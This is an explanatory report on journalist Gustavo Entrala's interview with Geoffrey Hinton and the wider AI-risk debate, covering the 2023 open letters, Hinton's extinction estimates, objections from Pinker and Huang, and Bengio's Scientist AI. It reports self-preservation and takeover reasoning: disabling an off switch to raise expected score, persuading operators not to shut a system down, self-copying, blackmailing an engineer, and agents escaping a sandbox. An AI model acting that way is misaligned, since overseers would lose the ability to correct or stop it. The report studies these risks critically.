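# Gustavo Entrala on AI risk and the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others

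## Who Gustavo Entrala is and which warnings are at issue

Gustavo Entrala is a Spanish journalist, innovation adviser and former agency founder who runs a Spanish-language YouTube channel. Around December 2025 he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind today's artificial intelligence and who now warns that people could lose control of it. Several other leading researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, share that fear, and some of them think the worst outcome is human extinction. Entrala is a communicator rather than a researcher, so his opinion isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is, but he helps decide what a large Spanish-speaking audience hears about it.

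### From newspapers to the Vatican to YouTube

Entrala trained as a journalist and helped the business paper Expansión and the sports paper Marca move online, according to *Caro Gustavo Entrala*, a profile that Escuelas Católicas, an association of Spanish Catholic schools, published in 2017 before he spoke at its congress. He and a partner, Carlos García-Hoz, then started the agency 101, which built fan websites for musicians such as Madonna and Alejandro Sanz. He later guided digital strategy for larger clients, including Nokia, Red Bull and the bank Bankinter, according to the Mexican business school IPADE, which hosted him for a talk.

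Entrala's best-known client was the Vatican. In the summer of 2009 a friend showed him a text in which Pope Benedict XVI wrote that the Church could avoid many communication problems if it understood the internet better. Entrala posted a letter to the Vatican's spokesman, Federico Lombardi. ABC's 2011 article *Un español convenció al Vaticano para que se lanzara a las redes* reports that Lombardi rang three months later, and that Entrala and García-Hoz held a three-day seminar in Rome that November. On the third day the group came up with the idea of gathering the Vatican's scattered news services on one site. Ten people at 101 worked on it from May 2010 to January 2011. Benedict announced the site, News.va, in June 2011 with his first tweet.

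Entrala also wanted the pope to have his own account, even if the pope posted only four or five times a year. He says he spent 2011 and 2012 persuading the Vatican. The resulting account, @Pontifex, had about ten million followers when Bergamo (2013) interviewed Entrala for the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S. Paulo. He told her that he saw the Catholic Church as a brand, and that a brand has to move people. In 2009 he had given the Vatican's press staff similar advice, telling them that an institution that wants to matter must turn up in people's conversations. He had done this kind of work for years before he sat down with Hinton, and it is different from judging technical claims.

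He no longer runs 101. LLYC's *Gustavo Entrala*, an undated profile from the communications consultancy on whose European advisory board he sits, describes him as an adviser to companies in banking, technology and consumer goods who has also been a consultant to the Spanish government. He writes a column for Forbes and gives workshops on digital culture and emerging technologies. LLYC puts his YouTube channel at more than 350,000 subscribers, a figure that may well be out of date and gives only a rough idea of how many people watched any one interview.

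### Hinton, Bengio and what they fear

Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, specializes in deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a huge number of internal settings, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Drawing on a New York Times report, Carmona (2023) writes in *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* that Hinton and two collaborators built a network in 2012 that became a foundation of the industry, and that he left Google in spring 2023 and joined the critics. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal. He, Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning.

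Their central worry is **loss of control**, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. Carlos José Guarnizo explains the reasoning in *La inteligencia que inquieta*, a 2026 essay in Sur about Entrala's interview with Hinton and another journalist's interview with Bengio. He writes that earlier tools, such as the hammer, were less intelligent than their makers and could not understand the people using them. Modern AI systems learn patterns from data and reach solutions that their designers did not plan. If such systems also become better than people at strategy, nobody can guarantee that people will stay in charge of them. Guarnizo reports that Bengio compares this to raising a tiger cub, because an AI system, like a grown tiger, could be dangerous without any malice.

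Guarnizo adds that every intelligence wants to keep itself running, acquire resources and escape restrictions. That claim is too strong. The usual argument is that these things are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with a different aim may pursue them as a means. Whether a particular system does so depends on its training and situation. An episode of the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos, with Bengio as the guest, describes how AI systems might do this by hacking other computers to copy themselves there, or by blackmailing an engineer. Bengio grants in the episode that many of these risks feel like science fiction, but he thinks they "might be coming at us much faster than we anticipate".

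The fear grows as the systems become more capable. **Superintelligence** is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence, a looser term that usually means AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. A system that is good only at chess or writing code is neither. Superintelligence matters to the argument because people now restrain software by understanding it better than it understands them, and they would lose that advantage against a superintelligence.

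**Extinction risk** is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Hinton is concerned with extinction through loss of control, though people might instead survive under systems they could no longer direct. He put the risk at 20 per cent on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, according to El Cronista's *El padrino de la inteligencia artificial lanzó una peligrosa predicción*. This figure is a personal judgement, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency, and experts who know the same facts can give very different numbers. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," Hinton told the University of Toronto, and he described himself as just sounding the alarm.

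**Alignment** is the task of making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what people intend. It is a separate problem from control, because losing the ability to switch a system off is dangerous only if the system is badly aligned. One obstacle, which Guarnizo raises, is that people have never agreed on what justice or the good is, so it is unclear which values a system should have. Another is that developers cannot write the right aims directly into a neural network. They have to shape it through training, and they have trouble checking what it has learned. Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI", a system built to recognise uncertainty, check information and describe the world honestly.

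Enrique Cortés Rello, who directs the AI hub at Tec de Monterrey, a Mexican university, rejected the premise. In *Artificial Intelligence may lead to human extinction?* (2023), he answered with a flat no. He argued that AI is a tool, and he also used the hammer as his example. He said that general intelligence existed only in science fiction, that nobody knew how to build it, and that systems like ChatGPT would not lead to it. Much of his argument rests on what ChatGPT could do in 2023, and that part is now out of date. The disagreement over whether AI is a tool like a hammer is still relevant. If an AI system stays a tool, the danger lies with whoever uses it. Hinton's warning is about systems that act on aims of their own, a possibility that becomes harder to dismiss as systems grow more capable.

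### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In the spring of 2023, two public appeals about ten weeks apart put these worries on front pages. People often confuse the two, but their signatories commit to quite different things.

The first was the **pause letter**, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published in March 2023. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. They said the race to build ever more powerful systems had got out of control. The best-known signatories were Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The number of signatures reported depends on the date of the count. Sánchez (2023), in *Los líderes del sector advierten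 sobre el 'riesgo de extinción'*, gives more than 1,000, and Cortés Rello more than 1,800. Sánchez, who was summarising a New York Times article, also notes that few people from the leading AI laboratories signed.

Another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published the **extinction statement** at the end of May 2023. Its signatories declared in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the laboratories signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as did hundreds of other executives, researchers and engineers. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the center, described it as a coming-out for people in the industry who had kept such fears to themselves.

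Bengio signed both texts. Hinton signed only the extinction statement; when the pause letter appeared he was still at Google.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | End of May 2023 |
| Publisher | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Content | A six-month halt to training systems beyond GPT-4 | Extinction risk from AI belongs with pandemics and nuclear war |
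| Hinton | Did not sign | Signed |
| Bengio | Signed | Signed |

The pause letter was a request for a specific action, with a stated length and threshold. The May extinction statement contains no request beyond the word "priority", which is surely part of why Altman could sign it and carry on building AI. According to Sánchez, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI separately suggested that the main AI companies cooperate, that researchers study large language models (the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT) more closely, and that governments create an international body for AI safety. A person can believe the whole extinction statement and still think a pause is a bad idea, so it is wrong to cite the statement as evidence that "the experts" want AI stopped.

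Sánchez was skeptical of the industry's position and asked why its leaders did not simply stop if they were really afraid. The standard answer is that a company or country that stops alone loses its lead to its rivals. Guarnizo describes the same problem, in which neither great powers nor corporations want to fall behind. This reasonably explains why the pause letter went to all the laboratories at once, but it is also a convenient argument for companies that would prefer to continue.

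### What came of them

No leading laboratory announced the six-month pause, and no government imposed it. By June 2023, Sánchez was writing that language model development was speeding up.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with the Statement on Superintelligence, which Hinton and Bengio both signed. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and under control, and strong public support for doing it. The ban goes further than the pause letter because it has no end date, but it is also more modest because laboratories could keep improving AI systems that fall short of superintelligence. Entrala interviewed Hinton about two months later, after the ban had replaced the six-month pause as the current proposal.

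By September 2026 the heads of the main AI companies were themselves calling for slower development, Portillo (2026) reported for the Spanish radio network Onda Cero. President Donald Trump answered that the "only control" AI needed was a strong and intelligent president like himself, and spoke of a sick conspiracy. Julio Gonzalo, a professor at Spain's distance-learning university UNED, was invited to explain the dispute on the network's programme La Brújula, and described a race to reach superintelligence. The programme also discussed the suspicion that the companies had issued their warning to gain control of the field. Sánchez had wondered something similar three years before. A company may fear the technology and also like the idea of rules that suit it.

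These calls came about nine months after Entrala spoke to Hinton, so nothing in that conversation could be a response to them. Entrala asked his questions without knowing that the companies would change their position.

### The record on Entrala

Most of what Entrala has made public about AI is on video, and there are few written accounts. The press portraits of him from 2011 to 2017 are about the Vatican and social media, and they predate the debate over ChatGPT by years. His writing includes the Forbes column and *Winter is Coming*, an open letter to chief executives that appeared in the Mexican management magazine Istmo during the pandemic. The letter opens with an emptied Madrid and business leaders who cannot switch off, subjects far removed from Hinton's warnings.

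The main written source for the Hinton interview is Guarnizo's essay for Sur, which should be used with some care. Guarnizo wrote it about five months after the interview and says he had help from AI. He often doesn't mark where Hinton's statements end and his own reflections on Prometheus, Frankenstein and Darwin begin. He quotes Hinton's advice to "learn to think" but nothing Entrala said. Jon Hernández, not Entrala, interviewed Bengio in May 2026, though this report's title could suggest otherwise by naming Hinton and Bengio together.

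An interview is an awkward source for the interviewer's own views. A host may ask whether AI will kill us all because he believes it will, because he doubts it and wants to hear the case, or because his audience is wondering. Choosing Hinton as a guest shows that Entrala thought the warning was worth an hour of his viewers' time, or that they would watch it. Evidence that he believes it himself would have to come from what he has said as his own view, outside his questions to guests.

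## The interview with Geoffrey Hinton

In his essay for Sur, Guarnizo doesn't give the title or length of Entrala's interview with Hinton, or the order of the questions, so readers can't tell from the essay how Entrala introduced Hinton, where he pressed him or where he let an answer go. Entrala may have put other experts' counterarguments to Hinton, as the journalist Nicholas Thompson did on stage, according to *Are we creating alien beings?*, Digital Watch's summary of that session.

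Guarnizo plainly attributes one claim to Hinton, who insisted to Entrala that AI systems could surpass people in many kinds of intellectual work and that, beyond that point, there is no guarantee people could fully control them. This claim is fairly careful, and it isn't about extinction. Guarnizo also suggests that humanity may stop being the planet's dominant intelligence without physically disappearing, but he offers this as an intuition he finds in Hinton's words. Anyone who cites the interview as Hinton predicting the end of humanity goes beyond what Guarnizo reports.

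Guarnizo writes that Hinton also warned about the future of work, and then lists lawyers, programmers, analysts and designers who are finding that software can do part of their job. The list seems to be Guarnizo's own. His remark that the industrial revolution replaced physical strength and AI is starting to replace intellectual ability may also be his own. But Hinton made the same comparison in a June 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett, the host of The Diary of a CEO, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), and he may well have repeated it to Entrala. This worry is fairly new for Hinton. Fortune reports that he changed his stance on job losses and came to fear that AI would put people out of work and widen the gap between rich and poor.

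Guarnizo interprets Hinton's advice to "learn to think" as a criticism of schools that drill technical procedures and a call for critical thinking, ethical judgement and creativity. Six months earlier, Hinton had given Bartlett the more practical advice that plumbing was a good bet, because machines would take a long time to match human hands. The two answers are compatible, since the advice about plumbing concerns which jobs will last and "learn to think" concerns what an education is for. Still, "learn to think" is odd advice from a man who expects machines to think better than people do, and it deserved a follow-up question, which Entrala may have asked.

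### How people could lose control

Hinton gave Entrala a conclusion about control, but Guarnizo reports little of the reasoning behind it beyond the unpredictability of complex systems. The detailed reasoning below comes from Hinton's other interviews, some from before he met Entrala and some after.

Hinton's argument starts with how digital systems learn. A neural network's knowledge lies in the strengths of its connections, which are numbers. A company can run thousands of identical copies on different material, work out how each copy's numbers should change, and apply the average change to all of them, so that every copy has what all the copies learned. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same wiring and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. They have to put what they know into sentences. Hinton told Bartlett that people exchange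 perhaps ten bits a second this way, while copies of a network can exchange trillions, according to The Singju Post's transcript. On those figures, the copies share knowledge at least a hundred billion times faster. He also discussed the advantages of digital intelligence in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*.

Fast sharing explains how a system could come to know far more than any person, but it doesn't show that the system would also plan better, and the argument depends on both. Hinton expects AI to do both soon. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he predicts that the new beings will be much smarter than people.

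A very clever system would be harmless if it did only what people wanted, but Hinton doubts that it would. His reason is that a system pursues subgoals, smaller aims that help it reach the goal it was given. For example, a traveller who wants to get to Europe first has to get to an airport. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built* (Rothman, 2023), a profile for The New Yorker, Hinton named the most general subgoal as "get more control," which helps whether the task is curing a disease or selling shoes.

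Staying switched on is useful in the same way. Suppose a system scores 1 for finishing its task and 0 if somebody shuts it down first, and there is a one in ten chance of a shutdown. Its expected score is 0.9. If it can disable the switch and is then sure to finish, its expected score rises to 1, so it has a reason to do so even without any fear of death or dislike of people. The designer could also give a score of 1 for a shutdown, but then the system might provoke one if that were easier than doing the work.

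Hinton put the point more bluntly in September 2026, the month he addressed a briefing for US senators. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he argues that the main concern of present systems is achieving whatever goal people give them, not people's well-being. Even if nobody intends harm, an AI system "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

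Hinton thinks people may not be able to avert these dangers by switching a system off, because a system cleverer than they are could talk them out of it. Fortune (2024) reports that he told the television programme 60 Minutes in October 2023 that AI systems will be very good at convincing people, because they will have learned from every novel ever written and from all of Machiavelli. A system could do this without a robot body, as long as it could talk to someone who has the password.

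Hinton's comparisons between people and future AI have become less flattering to people. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024) reports that in December 2024 he likened people beside a future AI to three-year-old children. By October 2026 he was comparing them to rats. ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) reports that he argued in Tenerife that people will one day fail to understand things an AI tells them, just as rats don't understand prime numbers. If he is right, the people in charge would be approving plans they couldn't check, and would struggle to tell a dishonest explanation from an honest one.

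Losing control of AI would lead to extinction only if something then killed everybody. On the BBC programme Newsnight in September 2026, Hinton mentioned cyberattacks and a lethal virus developed by AI, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). He explains this step least. People might be useful to a system that had taken control, harmless to it or in its way, and the general point about subgoals doesn't settle which. He is firmer that a takeover would be irreversible. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) summarises an interview in which he told The Guardian that people would get no second chance.

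### Why would it want power?

Perhaps the best objection is that Hinton's argument assumes a machine would have human ambition. The psychologist Steven Pinker raised it in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) returns to the subject and separates AI safety from AI doom. Intelligence, in his view, is the ability to find means to an end, and it doesn't supply the end. People crave dominance because they descend from animals that competed for mates and food. Engineers don't have to build that craving into a machine, and they test what they build and add safeguards as they go. LeCun, Hinton's fellow Turing Award winner, reaches a similar conclusion. Hinton told Bartlett that LeCun thinks people will stay in control because they are the ones building the systems.

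Hinton replies with the subgoal argument, which holds that a system doesn't have to crave power to seek it, because power is useful for whatever else it is trying to do. This is a good reply to the idea that only an ambitious machine could be dangerous, but a weaker one to the rest of the objection, since engineers who choose a system's goals might also be able to train it to leave the off switch alone. Hinton doesn't rule this out. He told Rothman that the research question is how to stop AI systems from ever wanting to take control, and that nobody knows the answer. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, a few months before he spoke to Entrala, he proposed an answer, which was to give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. So he agrees with Pinker that a system's motives depend on how it is designed, but they disagree about whether engineers will learn to design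 those motives reliably before the systems become too capable to correct.

That is partly an empirical question, and some evidence has emerged since the Entrala interview. Hinton pointed The Guardian to a group of AI agents that had broken out of their sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He argued that people regarded such things as pure fantasy a few years ago, and now they have happened. The episode is evidence against the view that safeguards will hold. It is much weaker evidence that a system would seize power over people, because escaping from a test environment is far easier than defeating everyone who would try to stop it.

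Hinton could also be right even if the objection is correct, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 or 20 per cent already believes that it probably won't happen.

### What his percentages cover

Hinton has given many estimates, and they don't all refer to the same event or the same period.

| When | Where | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Public statements after he left Google | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences for humanity |
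| December 2024 | BBC radio | 10 to 20% | Extinction within 30 years |
| June 2025 | The Diary of a CEO | 10 to 20% | AI wiping people out, with no period given |
| September 2026 | BBC Newsnight | About 10% | AI killing everyone, in reply to a claim about the next ten years |
| October 2026 | The Guardian | 10 to 20% | Extinction in the coming decades |
| October 2026 | El País | 1% | AI "will destroy us", with no period in the headline |

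The 20 per cent that El Cronista reported from the Bartlett interview is the top of a range. Hinton told Bartlett that he often says 10 to 20 per cent, and that this was just gut feeling. In April 2025 he gave the American network CBS the same range for a different event, AI taking over, which people might survive.

From 2024 until the El País headline, Hinton's percentage barely changed, but the period shortened. According to 凤凰网, he said on Newsnight that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. A lower percentage can go with a more urgent warning if the period is shorter. A 15 per cent risk spread evenly over 30 years is about half a per cent a year, while a 10 per cent risk over ten years is about one per cent a year. Hinton doesn't make this calculation himself, and his guesses are too rough for it to be more than an illustration.

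Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects all of these numbers. In September 2026 he said that he loved Hinton but hated his predictions, and that the extinction figure was based on neither science nor research. He added that it wasn't scientific just because a scientist had said it. Hinton answered in The Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything. According to 凤凰网, he compared the figure to a warning that a car has a 10 per cent chance of overturning. Nobody would get in, and the number is meant to show that the risk is serious. Huang is right that no data support the figure. But that doesn't show that the risk is zero, and a policy of carrying on as usual also depends on a guess about the risk.

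*Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), an El País interview of 21 October, quotes Hinton in its headline as saying that he is not a doomer and that there is "a 1% chance it will destroy us". It is hard to believe that he had lowered his usual estimate to a tenth or less. Six weeks earlier he had told Newsnight that it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1 per cent, and the Guardian interview, with its estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, had appeared by the middle of October, days before the El País piece.

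He may have had a narrower event or a shorter period in mind, or he may have meant that even 1 per cent would be too much. He may also have been speaking loosely, since he admits to guessing these numbers. It's unclear from the headline which he meant. Alpañés introduces him as a man who now devotes his time to warning about AI and partly regrets his life's work, which doesn't suggest that he had stopped worrying.

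Hinton did not sound reassured in the following weeks either. On 20 November, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported for Channel 4 News that he still thought companies were creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind. Four days later, *Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel y "padre" de la IA* (Jorge, 2026) quoted him from a German documentary as saying that if human history were a day, people would probably be in its last second. Jorge takes the image as a warning about how quickly an irreversible change could come, not as a date for extinction.

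Guarnizo reports no percentage from Hinton's conversation with Entrala. At the time, Hinton's usual public figure was 10 to 20 per cent. The 1 per cent headline appeared about ten months later.

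## What Entrala himself says about the danger

The written sources on Entrala don't show whether he thinks Hinton is right. No statement of his own has turned up on loss of control, extinction risk, the pause letter, the extinction statement, Bengio or any remedy, although his videos and Forbes columns may well contain one. His LLYC profile credits him with a talent for spotting trends but doesn't mention AI. Consultancies write such profiles to attract clients, so the omission doesn't indicate his opinion.

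His position is therefore unknown rather than neutral, because there is no evidence that he has considered the warning and decided not to take a side.

### Which warning would he be agreeing with?

Even if Entrala said clearly that AI worries him, he could mean any of several very different dangers. *What Exactly Are the Dangers Posed by A.I.?*, a Spanish summary by Mexico's national university (UNAM) of a New York Times article, sorts the dangers by when they might arrive: disinformation in the short term, job losses in the medium term and loss of control in the long term. It cites an estimate by OpenAI researchers that large language models could affect at least a tenth of the work of 80 per cent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of 19 per cent. A host who says that AI frightens him just after reading those figures may be thinking of his viewers' jobs.

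A person can also accept part of Hinton's warning without accepting all of it. Someone can agree that control isn't guaranteed without thinking that a system might well escape control and then kill everybody. If Entrala said that control worries him but the percentages are guesswork, it would be wrong to call him either a believer or a sceptic.

Support for regulation also doesn't by itself show that someone fears extinction. Many people who have no such fear want governments to regulate AI because of deepfakes or privacy.

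### Guests, titles and questions

Entrala's decision to interview Hinton is only weak evidence that he agrees with him. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of technology hosts who believe the warning would interview Hinton if they could, and so would 70 per cent of those who don't. Someone who thought it 50 per cent likely that Entrala believes the warning should then raise that to about 56 per cent on learning of the interview. A long run of alarmed guests and no critics would be stronger evidence, though it might still reflect what viewers like to watch.

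Titles are worse evidence because they are written to attract clicks. Two headlines on the Argentine news site Infobae about Jon Hernández, the Spanish AI commentator who interviewed Bengio, show this. On 27 October 2026, *Hay que tener más miedo a perder el empleo por no usar* (Morales, 2026) quoted him as saying that people should fear losing their job through not using AI more than through using it. Seventeen days later, *Los riesgos de la IA y el futuro del empleo* (Hadad, 2026) quoted him as saying that "we are creating a technology we do not understand". A reader who saw only one of these headlines would take him for either an enthusiast or an alarmist.

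The title of Guarnizo's essay about the Hinton and Bengio interviews could mislead readers in a similar way. It places the two scientists before "the abyss of human creation", but "abyss" is Guarnizo's word, not Entrala's description of his own interview.

Questions are a little more informative, because some of them contain an assumption. A host who asks how long humanity has left takes the danger for granted, though he may be reflecting his audience's view rather than his own. What he says when he has no guest to draw out is much better evidence, particularly if he repeats it in different settings. His answers when someone else interviews him and his signature on an open letter are also much better evidence.

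Entrala's incentives don't reveal his views either, and they point in opposite directions. He advises companies on innovation, which might incline him to be upbeat about new technology, but he also runs a YouTube channel, where alarm can attract viewers.

### Bengio's warning and his proposal

In his conversation with Hernández on 8 May 2026, according to Sur, Bengio insisted that there is already empirical evidence of AI systems acting against human instructions, hiding information or developing strategies that nobody expected. Other researchers can check that claim by repeating the tests, which they can't do with Hinton's personal estimate of extinction risk. It is harder to conclude from misbehaviour in today's systems that people will lose control of much more capable ones. Developers might correct the fault as they go, or more capable systems might get better at hiding it.

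Guarnizo thinks Bengio's deepest worry may be about truth. Democracies depend on some shared reality, which universities, courts and newspapers help to maintain. Convincing lies used to take time and effort to produce, but AI can produce persuasive text and false images in almost unlimited quantities. This danger doesn't require a system to have aims of its own, so even people who regard AI as a mere tool can take it seriously.

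Bengio's answer to both problems is the "Scientist AI", a system that would look for the truth instead of trying to hold people's attention or please them. As he has described it elsewhere, it would predict and explain things but have no goals to pursue in the world, and so no reason to resist a shutdown. People could also use it to estimate the chance that an action proposed by a more active system would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

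The proposal has an obvious commercial problem because companies want systems that carry out tasks. Using the Scientist AI only to check other systems avoids part of this problem, but it then has to understand the plans of the system it is checking. If it is much less capable than that system, it will understand those plans no better than the people it is meant to protect.

Both scientists also see great benefits in AI, and Guarnizo mentions faster medical research and better use of energy. So if Entrala praises AI in medicine, that wouldn't show that he doubts their warnings.

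### Dans and Hernández

Two other Spanish commentators have said more in public. Enrique Dans, who teaches innovation at IE University in Madrid, objected in 2023 that people were using warnings of this kind to demonise machine learning. This puts him on the doubting side, though he could still think some of the risks are real.

His later columns are less clear on the point. *La inteligencia artificial y las reacciones absurdas que genera* (Dans, 2025), published that February, starts from The New York Times's decision to bring AI tools into its newsroom, where staff could use them to suggest edits, headlines and interview questions. The column is not evidence of his view on extinction, although its title looks like a dismissal of Hinton and Bengio.

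In December 2025, around the time of Entrala's interview with Hinton, Dans wrote in his Invertia column *Y tu como piensas* (2025) that current AI was no more than an advanced prototype. He compares AI with the internet, which nobody twenty years earlier had imagined as it is now. He expects assistants that work out what people mean from scattered hints, without a perfectly worded instruction. He seems more fascinated than afraid, though he grants that the change raises important questions.

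Hinton could accept the word "prototype" without weakening his argument. If today's systems are an early version, people can learn little from them about how safe the finished product will be. An assistant that understands intentions better might also be safer, because it would be less likely to cause harm by following a badly worded order. But understanding what people want is different from caring about it, and the same skill would help a system manipulate somebody. It is unclear whether Dans still objects to the extinction warnings as he did in 2023.

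Hernández is closer to the people warning about AI. His remark that nobody understands the technology supports one premise of their argument, because people who can't explain how a system reaches its decisions will have trouble predicting when it will go wrong. But the remark alone doesn't show that AI could escape human control, since people can control things they don't understand, as they did with aspirin for decades before they knew how it worked. According to Hadad, Hernández also warned about the lack of regulation, so he sees a need for governments to act, but that isn't a call for a pause.

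Hernández can tell people to use AI, as he did in his October advice on jobs, and still think that society is handling it badly. A worker who refuses to use AI while everyone else adopts it may lose out, even if everyone would be safer with slower adoption. Companies give much the same reason for not stopping alone.

Hernández is also the more useful comparison for Entrala because, like him, he is a host who has interviewed one of the famous figures warning about AI. Hernández's opinions are easier to find because journalists have interviewed him about AI. The journalists who interviewed Entrala about the Vatican had no reason to ask him whether machines might escape human control.
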